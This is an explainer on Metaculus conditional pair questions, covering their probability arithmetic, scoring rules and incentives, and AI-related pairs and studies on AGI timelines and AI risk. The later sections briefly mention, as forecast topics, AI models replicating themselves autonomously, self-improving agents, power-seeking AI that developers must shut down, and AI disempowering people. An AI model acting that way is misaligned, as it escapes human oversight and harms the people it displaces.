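# Metaculus conditional pairs: forecasting how one event changes the odds of another

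## What is a conditional pair, and what do its two numbers say?

A conditional pair is a type of question on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. It links two questions already on the site. The forecaster gives two probabilities: how likely the second event is if the first one happens, and how likely it is if the first one does not. The difference between the two probabilities shows how strongly the forecaster connects the events. It does not necessarily mean that one event would cause the other, since something else may cause both.

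The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. In 2022 it became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter binds it to a public purpose alongside profit (Metaculus, 2022). Its users give probabilities for events that staff can later check, and the site scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Users state their probabilities directly rather than betting, whereas traders on a prediction market buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the forecast (Metaculus FAQ). Some tournaments do pay prizes, including $5,000 for the cup that runs from August 2026 to January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

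The site computes a community prediction by taking the median, or middle value, of each user's latest forecast, with more weight on newer ones. One extreme forecast moves the median very little. Ignoring the weights, the median of 80%, 60% and 20% is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the lowest forecast dropped to 1%. The community prediction excludes bots unless a reader chooses to include them.

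### Parent, child and branches

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) contrasts an ordinary question, whether the Democrats will win the next election, with a conditional one, how likely a stock market crash is if they win. The answer to a conditional question is a conditional probability, written P(B|A), which is the probability that B happens if A does. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). This is the share of the possible futures in which A happens where B happens too.

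Metaculus calls A the parent question and B the child question. (In its launch post, the letters are reversed.) The pair has an if-yes branch, for P(B|A), and an if-no branch, for P(B|not A). Metaculus (2023) introduced the format with an example about Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Alphabet, which owns Google. The parent was whether Bing would have at least 5% of the search market in March 2024, and the child was whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community gave Alphabet's fall below $1 trillion a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it did not, a gap of 12 percentage points.

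Once the parent's outcome is known, Metaculus annuls the branch whose assumption proved false and scores the other. The child question, Metaculus' *Will Alphabet’s (GOOG) market capitalisation fall below $1 Trillion by 2025?* (2023), drew forecasts from some 89 people and resolved No in January 2025, so whichever branch was scored would also resolve No. A single No is weak evidence against a forecast of 44% or 56%. But Metaculus had opened the child question only in the month of the launch, so the two figures were early impressions and illustrate the format more than they reflect a considered view of Alphabet.

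The other pairs in the launch post were mostly about politics and war. In one, the parent was China's GDP overtaking that of the United States by 2030, and the child was a war between the two countries by 2035. Another paired a US debt default with a Democratic victory in the 2024 presidential election. Metaculus advised people to choose events where one may lead to the other, or where a single factor probably drives both. The format was therefore meant for events that share a cause as well as for causes and their effects, though the company also hoped it would help people understand the impact of particular events and policy decisions.

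### Why two separate forecasts are not enough

Two people can agree on how likely Bing is to rise and how likely Alphabet is to fall, but still disagree about how the two are related. A conditional pair turns that otherwise implicit disagreement into numbers that people can discuss and score, which Metaculus gave as a main reason for the feature.

Suppose that three forecasters all put Bing's chance of reaching 5% at 10%, and all put Alphabet's chance of falling below $1 trillion at 45.2%. (Both figures are invented, and the odd decimal makes the sums come out.) On the two separate questions nobody could tell them apart. Their answers to the pair might look like this:

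| View of the connection | If-yes branch | If-no branch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing grows at Google's expense | 56% | 44% | +12 points |
| The two have nothing to do with each other | 45.2% | 45.2% | 0 |
| Bing grows only in a boom that lifts Alphabet too | 20% | 48% | −28 points |

The separate forecasts here are compatible with any if-yes value from 0% to 100%, but they limit the if-no value to between 39.1% and 50.2%. The if-no range is narrow because a forecaster who thinks Bing will probably fail has already done most of the thinking about that case when forecasting Alphabet. When the parent is unlikely, nearly all the new information in a pair is in the if-yes branch.

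Two yes-or-no events can turn out in four ways. The four probabilities must add up to 100%, so only three numbers can be chosen freely. P(A) and P(B) supply two, and either branch supplies the third. For the forecaster in the top row, the chance is 5.6% that both events happen, 4.4% that only Bing's rise happens, 39.6% that only Alphabet's fall happens, and 50.4% that neither happens.

These four numbers also give the conditional probability in the other direction. If that forecaster learned that Alphabet had fallen below $1 trillion, their probability that Bing had reached 5% would rise from 10% to 5.6/45.2, or 12.4%. It is easy to confuse this probability, P(A|B), with P(B|A), which is 56%.

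### The identity that ties the numbers together

The overall probability of B is an average of the two branches, in which each branch counts in proportion to the chance that its assumption comes true:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

With the Bing figures and a P(A) of 10%, this gives 0.10 × 56% + 0.90 × 44% = 5.6% + 39.6% = 45.2%. The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, by a Metaculus employee, describes the same way of reaching a single forecast by considering different worlds, what would happen in each, and how likely each world is. Its author uses conditional questions to draw out the models that experts have in their heads but haven't written down.

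A forecaster can also use the identity to work out how much news about the parent should change the forecast of the child. A Yes on Bing would raise the forecast of 45.2% by 10.8 points, and a No would lower it by 1.2 points. These changes add up to the 12-point gap, and the No changes the forecast less because the forecaster already expected it.

The identity is an easy way to check forecasts for consistency. P(B) is an average of the two branch probabilities, so it must lie between them. A forecaster who gives 56% and 44% for the branches and elsewhere puts Alphabet's fall at 30% has made a mistake, whatever probability they give Bing of reaching 5%. A P(B) of 50% is between the two, but it implies that Bing has an even chance of reaching 5%. If the forecaster has put that chance at 10%, at least one of the four numbers has to change, though the identity does not show which.

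It can also supply a missing branch. Somebody who has P(A), P(B) and the if-yes branch can solve for the if-no branch:

P(B|not A) = (P(B) − P(A) × P(B|A)) / P(not A)

If P(B) were 40%, P(A) 10% and the if-yes branch 56%, the if-no branch would have to be (40% − 5.6%) / 0.9, or 38.2%. The if-yes branch can be calculated the same way, but this means dividing by P(A), so when P(A) is small, small changes in the other numbers change the result a lot. With P(A) at 10% and the if-no branch at 44%, a P(B) of 45.2% gives an if-yes branch of 56%, while a P(B) of 46.2% gives 66%. A P(B) of 35% gives −46%, which is impossible, so the inputs must be inconsistent. People's forecasts are rarely precise to within a point, so for an unlikely parent it is much better to ask for the if-yes branch directly than to calculate it from the other forecasts.

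Some caution is in order when the numbers are community predictions, because medians do not obey the identity even if every forecaster does. Take three people with these answers:

| | P(A) | If-yes branch | If-no branch | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 20% | 60% | 20% | 28% |
| Second forecaster | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Third forecaster | 80% | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| Median | 50% | 60% | 20% | 48% |

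Each forecaster's row is consistent. But applying the identity to the medians of the first three columns gives 40%, while the median forecast of B is 48%. The real site has more sources of mismatch, because different people may forecast the parent, the child and the pair, and at different times. By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it, so the group of forecasters behind each number keeps changing.

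A discrepancy of a few points between community predictions therefore doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. A community forecast of B outside the range between the two branches is a clearer sign of a problem. If the same people answered every question, gave consistent forecasts, and agreed on which branch was higher, the median for B would have to fall between the medians for the branches. When it doesn't, the most likely explanations are stale forecasts, different forecasters on each question, or real inconsistency.

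### Ways to state the gap

The plainest measure of the gap is the difference in percentage points, P(B|A) − P(B|not A). One can also divide one branch by the other to get a ratio, or compare odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the odds ratio is the odds in the if-yes branch divided by the odds in the if-no branch. The measures can give very different impressions of the same pair, as three pairs with the same 12-point gap show:

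| If-yes branch | If-no branch | Gap | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 44% | 12 points | 1.27 | 1.62 |
| 13% | 1% | 12 points | 13 | 14.8 |
| 99% | 87% | 12 points | 1.14 | 14.8 |

Percentage points are the natural unit for someone with something at stake. If B would cost a firm $1 million, a 12-point gap changes the expected loss by $120,000, whichever row it comes from. For rare events, though, points can make a large relative change look small. A catastrophe whose probability rises from 0.1% to 1% has moved by less than one point but become ten times as likely.

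The ratio depends on how the question is worded. In the bottom row, B is only 1.14 times as likely in the if-yes branch. For the opposite event, that B does not happen, the branches are 1% and 13%, so it is 13 times as likely in the if-no branch. The odds ratio has the same size under either wording. It also stays the same when parent and child are swapped. Swapping them in the Bing pair gives a gap of only 4.4 points, between 12.4% and 8.0%, but the odds ratio is still 1.62. The odds ratio is therefore the better measure of how closely two events go together, though it is hard to picture. Here "gap" means the difference in percentage points, which is safest to quote alongside the two branches.

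### The feature since 2023

Metaculus launched conditional pairs in February 2023, at first for yes-or-no questions only. When christian (2023) announced them on a discussion forum in *Metaculus Introduces New 'Conditional Pair' Forecast Questions for Making Conditional Predictions*, only administrators could create pairs, but a colleague told a reader that users would be able to do so soon. Metaculus then opened the format to its users, who pick two existing questions and submit the pair. Moderators review it before it goes into the feed.

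On 31 March 2023 Metaculus added a histogram for each branch, which shows whether a median of 50% comes from a crowd that agrees on 50% or from two camps near 10% and 90%. Metaculus also let people build pairs from the subquestions of a question group, a set of related questions on one page, such as whether something will happen by 2025, by 2026 or by 2027.

Metaculus made a larger change in May 2023, when it allowed the child to be a date or a quantity. In the example from christian's *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions to Explore Relationships Between Events* (2023), the parent is SpaceX's Starship reaching orbit that year, and the child is the date on which humans reach Mars. The forecaster now gives a probability distribution in each branch. The identity still holds for any particular date. For example, the chance of a landing before 2040 is the weighted average of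 the chances in the two branches. But there is now a separate gap for every date, and a summary such as the difference between the two median dates leaves out much of that information.

In October 2023 Metaculus started a tournament with a new conditional pair each week. *Metaculus Launches Conditional Cup to Explore Linked Forecasts* (christian, 2023) presented the tournament as a way to work through possible scenarios. In August 2025, according to Metaculus' *News*, the company introduced question links, an experimental feature that lets users connect related questions. In early 2026 it began testing whether bots forecast better when they can follow these links and use a change in one question's forecast to update the next.

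Users can still create conditional pairs. According to the Metaculus FAQ as of November 2026, they choose "conditional pair" on the page for new questions and then select a parent and a child. The FAQ also requires both to be existing yes-or-no questions, which conflicts with the May 2023 extension that allowed dates and quantities as children. Either Metaculus no longer accepts such children in new pairs, or nobody has updated that sentence in the FAQ.

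## How are conditional pairs resolved and scored?

A conditional pair resolves in two steps, one for the parent and one for the child. In the Metaculus FAQ's example, the parent is whether it will rain today and the child is whether it will rain tomorrow. If it rains today, the parent resolves Yes, and Metaculus annuls the if-no branch, which assumed a dry day. If tomorrow is then dry, the child and the if-yes branch both resolve No. Metaculus scores the if-yes branch like any other yes-or-no question. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain tomorrow in that branch does fairly well, and their forecast in the if-no branch doesn't affect their score.

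Metaculus annuls a question when a key assumption turns out to be false, and resolves a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. It used the ambiguous resolution for a question on whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022, because there was no clear evidence that enough of them had. Metaculus doesn't score annulled or ambiguous questions.

### When the parent or the child does not resolve normally

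If the child is ambiguous, the surviving branch is too, since it always takes the child's value. The FAQ's rules for pairs don't cover a parent that is ambiguous or annulled. Scoring neither branch would be sensible then, since neither assumption has come true.

The child can also resolve first. Alphabet's value could have fallen below $1 trillion in 2023, months before anyone knew Bing's market share for March 2024. One branch would then be certain to resolve Yes, but nobody could tell which one until the parent resolved. If both branches stayed open until then, everyone could enter 99.9% on each and get a nearly perfect score for the remaining time. Whoever writes a pair can avoid this problem by choosing a parent that will resolve before the child can. The FAQ has no rule for this case either, but Metaculus has published the website's code, so a programmer could look up how the site handles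 both cases.

### Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus uses two main scores, and both depend on p, the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that actually occurred. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a formula for the Baseline score that simplifies to:

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log2 p)

Here log2 p is the power to which 2 must be raised to give p, so it is −1 for 50% and −2 for 25%. A forecast of 50% scores 0, complete confidence in the right answer would score 100, and each halving of p lowers the score by 100 points. A forecast of 80% scores 68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. Metaculus only accepts yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so scores range from −897 to +99.9. In November 2023 the median score on yes-or-no questions was +17.

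The child question in the Bing pair resolved No. The community's if-no forecast of 44% gave No a 56% chance, so it earns 16 points if that branch is scored. The if-yes forecast of 56% gave No a 44% chance, so it loses 18 points if that branch is scored instead.

Logarithmic scoring penalizes confident errors heavily. Metaculus says it prefers this method to the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, because the logarithm is more sensitive to forecasts below 10% or above 90%. This matters because one of the site's main aims is to forecast unlikely events with large consequences.

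The Peer score compares forecasters with one another:

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln G)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and G is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the other forecasters gave to the actual outcome. (For two numbers, the geometric mean is the square root of their product.) Suppose three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the event happens. For the first, G is the square root of 0.6 × 0.2, or about 35%, and the score is +84. The other two score +41 and −124. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, apart from rounding, so a hard question doesn't lower everyone's score. This makes it fairer to compare people who answered different questions. On a conditional pair, though, the comparison covers only those who forecast the surviving branch. When there are few of them, one extreme forecast can change everyone else's score considerably.

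### Averaging over time

Both scores are averages over the life of the question, so each forecast counts in proportion to how long it stands. In an example from the Scores FAQ, a question is open for five days and resolves Yes. A user makes no forecast on the first day, enters 40% on the second, raises it to 70% on the third, keeps it there on the fourth and raises it to 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

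If a question resolves early, each day left until its scheduled close scores zero. This removes an incentive to exaggerate early forecasts, though it can seem harsh on people who were right. For example, a worker might have a 20% chance of losing their job at a review this week, and otherwise a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. Honest forecasts that they will lose the job this year are 24% this week and 5% afterwards. Without the zeros, an honest forecaster would expect 36 points, while someone who entered 99% for the first week and 5% afterwards would expect 68. With the zeros, the honest forecaster would expect 56 points and the other would expect 48.

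Averaging also affects what the score on a conditional pair measures. Once it has rained today, "if it rains today, will it rain tomorrow?" is the same question as "will it rain tomorrow?". If the surviving branch stays open after the parent resolves, part of its score comes from forecasts that are effectively unconditional.

### Why honesty is still the best policy

A forecaster might suspect that annulment changes the best answer, for example by making it safe to exaggerate on a branch that will probably never count. It does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that P(B|A) is q but enters r on the if-yes branch. Writing S(p) for the Baseline score, the expected score on that branch is:

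P(A) × [q × S(r) + (1 − q) × S(1 − r)] + P(not A) × 0

The part in square brackets is the expected score on an ordinary question. With a logarithmic score, it is highest when r equals q, which is why statisticians call the score proper. P(A) multiplies the bracket and does not depend on r, so it scales the expected score without changing which r is best. The same argument works for the Peer score, because other people's forecasts don't depend on r either. For the if-no branch, P(not A) replaces P(A).

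The table applies this to someone who believes that B has an 80% chance if A happens:

| Forecast entered | Expected Baseline score if A is certain | Expected Baseline score if A has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +24 | +1.2 |
| 80% | +28 | +1.4 |
| 90% | +21 | +1.1 |
| 99% | −34 | −1.7 |

The honest answer is best in both columns.

This argument assumes that the forecast has no influence on A. If a government consults the pair before choosing a policy, P(A) may depend on r, and a forecaster could gain by steering the government towards the branch on which they expect to score well. (Making the decision partly at random is one remedy.)

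Prizes can also weaken the argument. Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked most tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, and it divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. Doubling a positive total therefore quadruples the prize, which gives people some reason to gamble. Metaculus considers the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, since luck then tends to average out. But in a tournament of conditional pairs, annulment removes half the forecasts, so luck matters more.

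### Why improbable parents reward little work

The last column of the table also shows how much possible annulment lowers the expected score. A forecaster who correctly forecasts 80% expects 28 points on a branch that is sure to count, but only 1.4 on the if-yes branch if A has a 5% chance. If a day of research would correct this person's forecast from 65% to 80%, it would add about 8 expected points on an ordinary question and 0.4 on the if-yes branch. Someone who forecasts for points would therefore gain more by spending the day on something else.

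The incentive to think about the connection between the events is weaker still. The forecaster in the Bing example gave Bing a 10% chance of reaching its target, and their forecasts for Alphabet were 56% if it did and 44% if it didn't. Suppose they instead enter their overall forecast for Alphabet, 45.2%, in both branches. They lose 3.4 points on average if Bing succeeds and close to zero if it fails. The expected loss over the whole pair is about 0.4 points, so the score barely penalises them for treating the events as unrelated, even though the pair is meant to reveal how they are connected.

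Copying the community prediction takes even less effort and usually gives a decent score, because the community does better than most individuals. Many tournaments hide the community prediction at first to prevent this. Once it is visible, forecasts on an improbable branch may add little independent judgement.

Many policies of interest are improbable parents, because a particular treaty or ban, defined precisely enough to resolve and given a deadline, often has only a small chance of happening. Metaculus' *Will the first offensive nuclear detonation by 2024 be against a battlefield* (2021), a single conditional question from before pairs launched, shows what can happen when the condition isn't met. It asked what the target would be if there was a detonation. About 74 people forecast, and the community prediction was 65%. There was no detonation, so Metaculus annulled the question and nobody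 received a score.

Tournament organisers could give more weight to pairs with improbable parents. A weight of 20 would restore the expected score for a 5% parent to 28 points. But in the rare cases where A happened, an 80% forecast that turned out wrong would lose about 2,640 points, and one pair could decide the tournament. It may be better to pay for reasoning as well as accuracy. Metaculus already hires "Pro Forecasters", people with strong records who write down their reasons, for some of its projects. Many people also forecast because they find a question interesting, so an improbable parent does not always lead to careless answers.

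### The gap is never scored

Metaculus cannot score the gap between the two conditional forecasts, however likely the parent is. Once Bing has either reached 5% or failed to, no later evidence can show what Alphabet's value would have done in the other case. Suppose one person forecasts a 56% chance that Alphabet falls if Bing reaches 5% and a 44% chance if it doesn't, a gap of 12 points, while another forecasts 56% in both branches. If Bing reaches 5%, they get the same score. If Bing doesn't, the second person scores better if Alphabet falls and worse otherwise, but only because their if-no forecasts differ.

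People can still check whether the gap between two conditional forecasts is consistent with their other beliefs. Metaculus' *Conditional series*, an earlier set of conditional questions, encouraged forecasters to ask what their answers implied about an event's effect. It pointed to existing forecasts of carbon dioxide levels under Donald Trump, Joe Biden or Bernie Sanders as president. A forecaster who finds the difference between the forecasts for two presidents implausibly large has a reason to revise at least one of them. But this only tests consistency with the forecaster's other beliefs, which may be wrong.

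### What many pairs could show

With many pairs, one can test whether the surviving branches are well calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) did this for the site's first 48 resolved questions. It sorted the better forecasters' predictions into ranges such as 1–5% and 5–10%, then plotted how often the answer was Yes in each range. The same method would work for conditional pairs. Annulment does not bias the test, because an if-yes forecast only concerns cases where A happens, and those cases survive. The test should use forecasts made before the parent resolved, when the condition was still uncertain.

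The obvious source of data is the Conditional Cup, a weekly tournament that Metaculus started in October 2023. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* page, it ran until 31 December 2024 and was planned to include about 60 pairs and end with a "champion of conditional forecasting". Metaculus does not appear to have published the results or named a champion. There also seems to be no public calibration analysis of conditional pairs, from the Cup or elsewhere. Metaculus' record on ordinary questions is some reason for optimism, but it does not show that the same people forecast well under an assumption they think is unlikely to come true.

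Even with full results, the Cup would be a weak test because its 60 pairs can produce at most 60 scored branches. If a dozen had forecasts near 70%, the share that resolved Yes would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so only severe miscalibration would be detectable. If every parent had a 5% chance, only about three if-yes branches would be scored.

Good calibration would not show that the gaps between branches were informative, either. Someone who ignores the parent and enters the same number in both branches can look well calibrated if the true connections are positive in some pairs and negative in others, because the errors cancel. A more revealing test would compare each surviving branch's forecast with the same people's unconditional forecast of the child at the same time. If the forecasters understand the connection, the conditional forecast should score better on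 average.

That test needs a lot of data. If the true probabilities in the Bing pair were 56% and 44%, the if-yes forecast would beat the overall forecast of 45.2% by 3.4 points on average, but the difference on any one pair would be either +31 or −32 points. Making the average advantage twice its standard error would take about 340 independent if-yes branches of this kind. If each parent had a 10% chance of happening, getting that many branches would take about 3,400 pairs.

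## What have conditional forecasts said about AI, and how many people made them?

Few people have answered Metaculus's conditional pairs about AI. The four pairs in the table had between 11 and 28 forecasters each. For comparison, 99 people on Metaculus forecast how full Italy's gas storage would be on 15 May 2026, and about 1,900 forecast when the first general AI system will arrive.

| Parent | Child | If-yes branch | If-no branch | Parent's outcome | Forecasters |
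|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026 | Date of artificial general intelligence | 16 May 2030 | 15 April 2028 | No | 15 |
| US restricts compute before 2026 | Date AIs can develop AI software | 13 July 2028 | 10 April 2027 | No | 12 |
| A language model passes a test of autonomous replication before 2025 | Training of a language model pauses over a dangerous capability | 3% | 1% | No | 28 |
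| US bans TikTok or forces its sale | US and China sign an AI treaty | 1% | 5% | Yes | 11 |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. In one Metaculus pair, forecasters expected AGI two years later if three labs agreed to hold back than if they didn't. In another, they expected it 15 months later if compute, the processing power developers use to train AI, was restricted. Both parent questions resolved No, so no outcome can test the later dates.

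The other two pairs come from the Conditional Cup, and both have finished. Autonomous replication means that a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. In the replication pair, no model passed the test in time, and Metaculus resolved the if-no branch No because no pause in training occurred. In the TikTok pair, the parent came true, and Metaculus resolved the if-yes branch No because there was no treaty. A forecast of 1% earned about 98.5 Baseline points in both pairs. Entering the annulled branch's number instead would have earned 95.6 points in the replication pair and 92.6 in the TikTok pair, so the outcomes barely distinguish people who saw a connection from people who didn't.

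Ordinary questions on similar subjects attract more people. One question about a US-China treaty limiting AGI had 110 forecasters, ten times as many as the TikTok pair.

### An if-no branch that should match an ordinary question

Once the labs had failed to constrain capabilities before 2026, the if-no branch of the first pair became equivalent to its child question, which is when AGI will arrive. The child's short title in the pair, "Date of Artificial General Intelligence", is also the one Metaculus uses for the question with 1,900 forecasters. The two dates should therefore match, but in June 2026 the forecast on the ordinary question was November 2032, about four and a half years later than the if-no branch. The branch's date was also six weeks earlier than the site's estimate for "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone.

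The ordinary estimate has since moved a lot. It was 8 November 2030 in October, and by December 2026 Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* gave 15 April 2030, still two years later than the if-no branch's estimate in June.

Outdated forecasts are a likely reason for the mismatch. Metaculus had not yet resolved the if-no branch in June, but people could forecast AGI on the ordinary question instead, where many more people would see it. The small number of forecasters also matters. In October, the middle half of the community's probability for AGI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. If individual best guesses varied that much, the median of 15 people picked at random would typically differ from the median of a large crowd by about two years, and the median of 1,900 people by about two months. Both estimates are probably too high, because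 the range also includes each person's own uncertainty. Chance alone might explain a discrepancy of two years, but probably not one of four and a half. The 15 people also chose to answer, and they may have expected AGI unusually soon.

Just a few new forecasters can move a median of this kind. Suppose 15 people give these years for AGI: 2026, 2026, 2027, 2027, 2027, 2028, 2028, 2028, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2033, 2035, 2038 and 2045. The median is 2028. If two more people forecast 2035, the median becomes 2030, and if four do, it becomes 2031. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, so the real change could be larger. In a crowd of 1,900, two newcomers would also move the median by one place in the ranking, but that would hardly change the date.

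In November 2025, the community prediction for Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024) similarly moved by 20 percentage points in a week, to 40%. Deep learning is the technique behind most current AI. The question had 29 forecasters.

### The 2023 workshop

In 2023 Metaculus collected conditional forecasts about AI policy at a two-day workshop, without using its conditional pairs. It held the workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in cutting-edge AI development. Participants worked in teams of experts on AI and policy, each with at least one professional forecaster, and Metaculus published the median forecasts in May. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered a typical question. Metaculus said the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience",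 meaning that new information or more thought could easily change them.

One set of forecasts concerned AI agents that improve themselves. Such an agent is a language model inside a program, called a wrapper, that lets it take actions and work through a task step by step. The model might improve its own wrapper, then use the better wrapper to improve it again. Participants gave this a 90% chance without restrictions on access to APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a model, and a 67% chance with them. They gave it a 60% chance if there were also export controls that stopped anyone in the US from openly releasing models above a certain power.

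Metaculus concluded that API restrictions could have a high impact, but its other numbers suggest the impact may be smaller. The participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, and API restrictions together with export controls a 5% chance, which leaves 2% for API restrictions alone. The identity then gives the chance of self-improvement in that case as (7% × 67% − 5% × 60%) / 2%, or about 85%, which is not much below 90%. This result is fragile, since changing the 7% to 8% lowers it to 79%, and medians from a handful of people needn't be consistent. But it shows how much the 67% depends on what else happens if API restrictions pass.

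Workshop participants also put the chance of US compute restrictions by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened before then, and at 10% otherwise. They reasoned that an alarming but limited disaster could make politicians consider policies they would otherwise reject. The threshold was fairly low, since a disaster counted if it led a head of state or senior minister from any permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. Participants put the chance of such a disaster by 2030 at 80%.

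Metaculus's question on whether the US would restrict compute before 2026 has since resolved No. If the workshop used the same definition, its question also resolves No, with or without a catastrophe. That result hardly tests the forecasts of 30% and 10%. Participants also gave a 50% chance that three of the largest labs would jointly commit before 2027 to constraining capabilities or deployment. The similar parent question on Metaculus, with a deadline one year earlier, resolved No. If the US reaches 2027 without API restrictions, nobody will be able to test the 67% forecast.

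### Which pairs are worth answering?

With so few forecasters available, it matters which pairs they answer. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the most informative questions about one outcome, human extinction caused by AI before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. They asked each person to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and about 20 minutes on each one in a shorter list.

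The researchers ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which measures how much a person expects the answer to one question to change their belief about another. In the notation used here, with A for the indicator and B for extinction:

VOI = P(A) × D(P(B|A), P(B)) + P(not A) × D(P(B|not A), P(B))

D(q, p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p. For yes-or-no events it is:

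D(q, p) = q × log2(q/p) + (1 − q) × log2((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Someone who believes q expects to lose 100 × D Baseline points by entering p instead of q. VOI is therefore how much a person can expect their score on B to improve if they learn how A turned out. McCaslin and colleagues divide VOI by the largest possible gain, which comes from learning how B itself turned out. The result is the share of the person's uncertainty about B that the answer to A would remove, on average.

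Because the formula multiplies each change of belief by the chance of its happening, a pair with a large gap can have a low VOI. The table takes someone whose branches are 90% and 40%, a gap of 50 points, and varies the chance of the parent:

| P(A) | P(B) | VOI in Baseline points | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 21 | 23% |
| 10% | 45% | 7.2 | 7.3% |
| 1% | 40.5% | 0.8 | 0.8% |

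If the parent event A has a 1% probability, the forecaster will almost certainly learn that A did not happen, and will then lower their probability for B by half a percentage point.

An improbable parent can still be informative if much of the probability of B depends on it. One superforecaster in the study gave a 0.5% chance of "administrative disempowerment" by 2030, meaning that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like voting, banking or the internet. This person put the risk of extinction at 0.1% overall but at 10% if the disempowerment occurred. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of their estimated extinction risk was in scenarios where the disempowerment occurred, and the question would remove 25% of their uncertainty about extinction. Had they raised the risk only to 1%, still a tenfold increase, the question would have removed only 0.9%.

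### The comparison with platform questions

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Nine of the 13 scored higher for informativeness than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the study's questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. A scenario in which AI kills more than a million people and the world responds poorly scored highest, at 6.3%. The highest-scoring Metaculus or Manifold question, about success in aligning superhuman AI with human intentions, scored 0.28%.

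The selection process favoured the study's questions, however. The researchers chose most of their 13 because those questions had done well in a first round of ratings, partly by the same superforecasters, but chose the platform questions mainly for popularity. The ninefold difference is therefore not between typical questions from each source. Popular questions would also be expected to score low, since many people forecast AGI dates or chess-playing language models out of interest in the events themselves.

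Only seven or eight people rated each question, so one person could change the average a great deal. The disempowerment question ranked first among those for 2030, at 3.6%, but it would have averaged about 0.5% without the superforecaster who scored it at 25%. The superforecasters' average forecast for extinction was just as sensitive, rising from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a follow-up survey the next year because two of the seven who answered had raised their estimates.

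The 11 experts who rated questions put the risk at 17% on average, and found a different question most informative: whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. They also thought extinction more than twice as likely if developers had to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 as if they did not. Will Aldred, who had written the report on the 2023 workshop, questioned this in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. He accepted that such a warning shot would be a sign of more dangerous AI, but thought it might also reduce the risk by alarming governments into acting. The workshop's forecasts for compute restrictions point the same way. (Whether a gap reflects what an event reveals or what it causes is a separate problem.)

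### The study's own pairs

In August 2024 the institute posted several of its best questions online, partly to see whether people would answer them. It suspected they might be less fun than ordinary questions because they were complex and technical. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) contains four conditional pairs with the same child question, the user lbiii's (2024) *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* In October 2025, the forecast for that question was 2%, with 76 forecasters.

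The parent questions drew fewer forecasters. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 in January 2025, and the question on whether developers will shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050 had 12 in October 2024, two months after the series opened. The child question stays open until 2100, so under the site's default rule a forecast from August 2024 can count until early 2032.

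To be consistent, a forecast of P(B|A) cannot exceed the child's probability, P(B), divided by the parent's, P(A). The table shows this maximum for a P(B) of 2%, along with both branches of the same pairs on Manifold, from the market *Conditional on the following events*.

| Parent | Metaculus forecast of parent | Forecasters | Ceiling for if-yes branch | Manifold, if yes | Manifold, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
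| Administrative disempowerment by AI before 2030 | 7.9% | 16 | 25% | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 40% | 29 | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050 | 70% | 12 | 2.9% | 45% | 13% |
| Policy response is insufficient, if AI kills over a million people before 2050 | 80% | 34 | depends on the chance of the disaster | 66% | 4% |

Only two people had traded on the Manifold version, and its forecasts are hard to reconcile. Combined with Metaculus's forecasts for the parents, the revenue pair implies an 8% chance of extinction, while the shutdown pair implies 35%. Whatever the parents' probabilities, the revenue pair implies a chance between 5% and 13%, and the shutdown pair implies one between 13% and 45%. The two can match only at 13%, which would require certainty that revenue will keep doubling and that developers will never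 shut down a power-seeking AI.

### AI forecasters as a remedy

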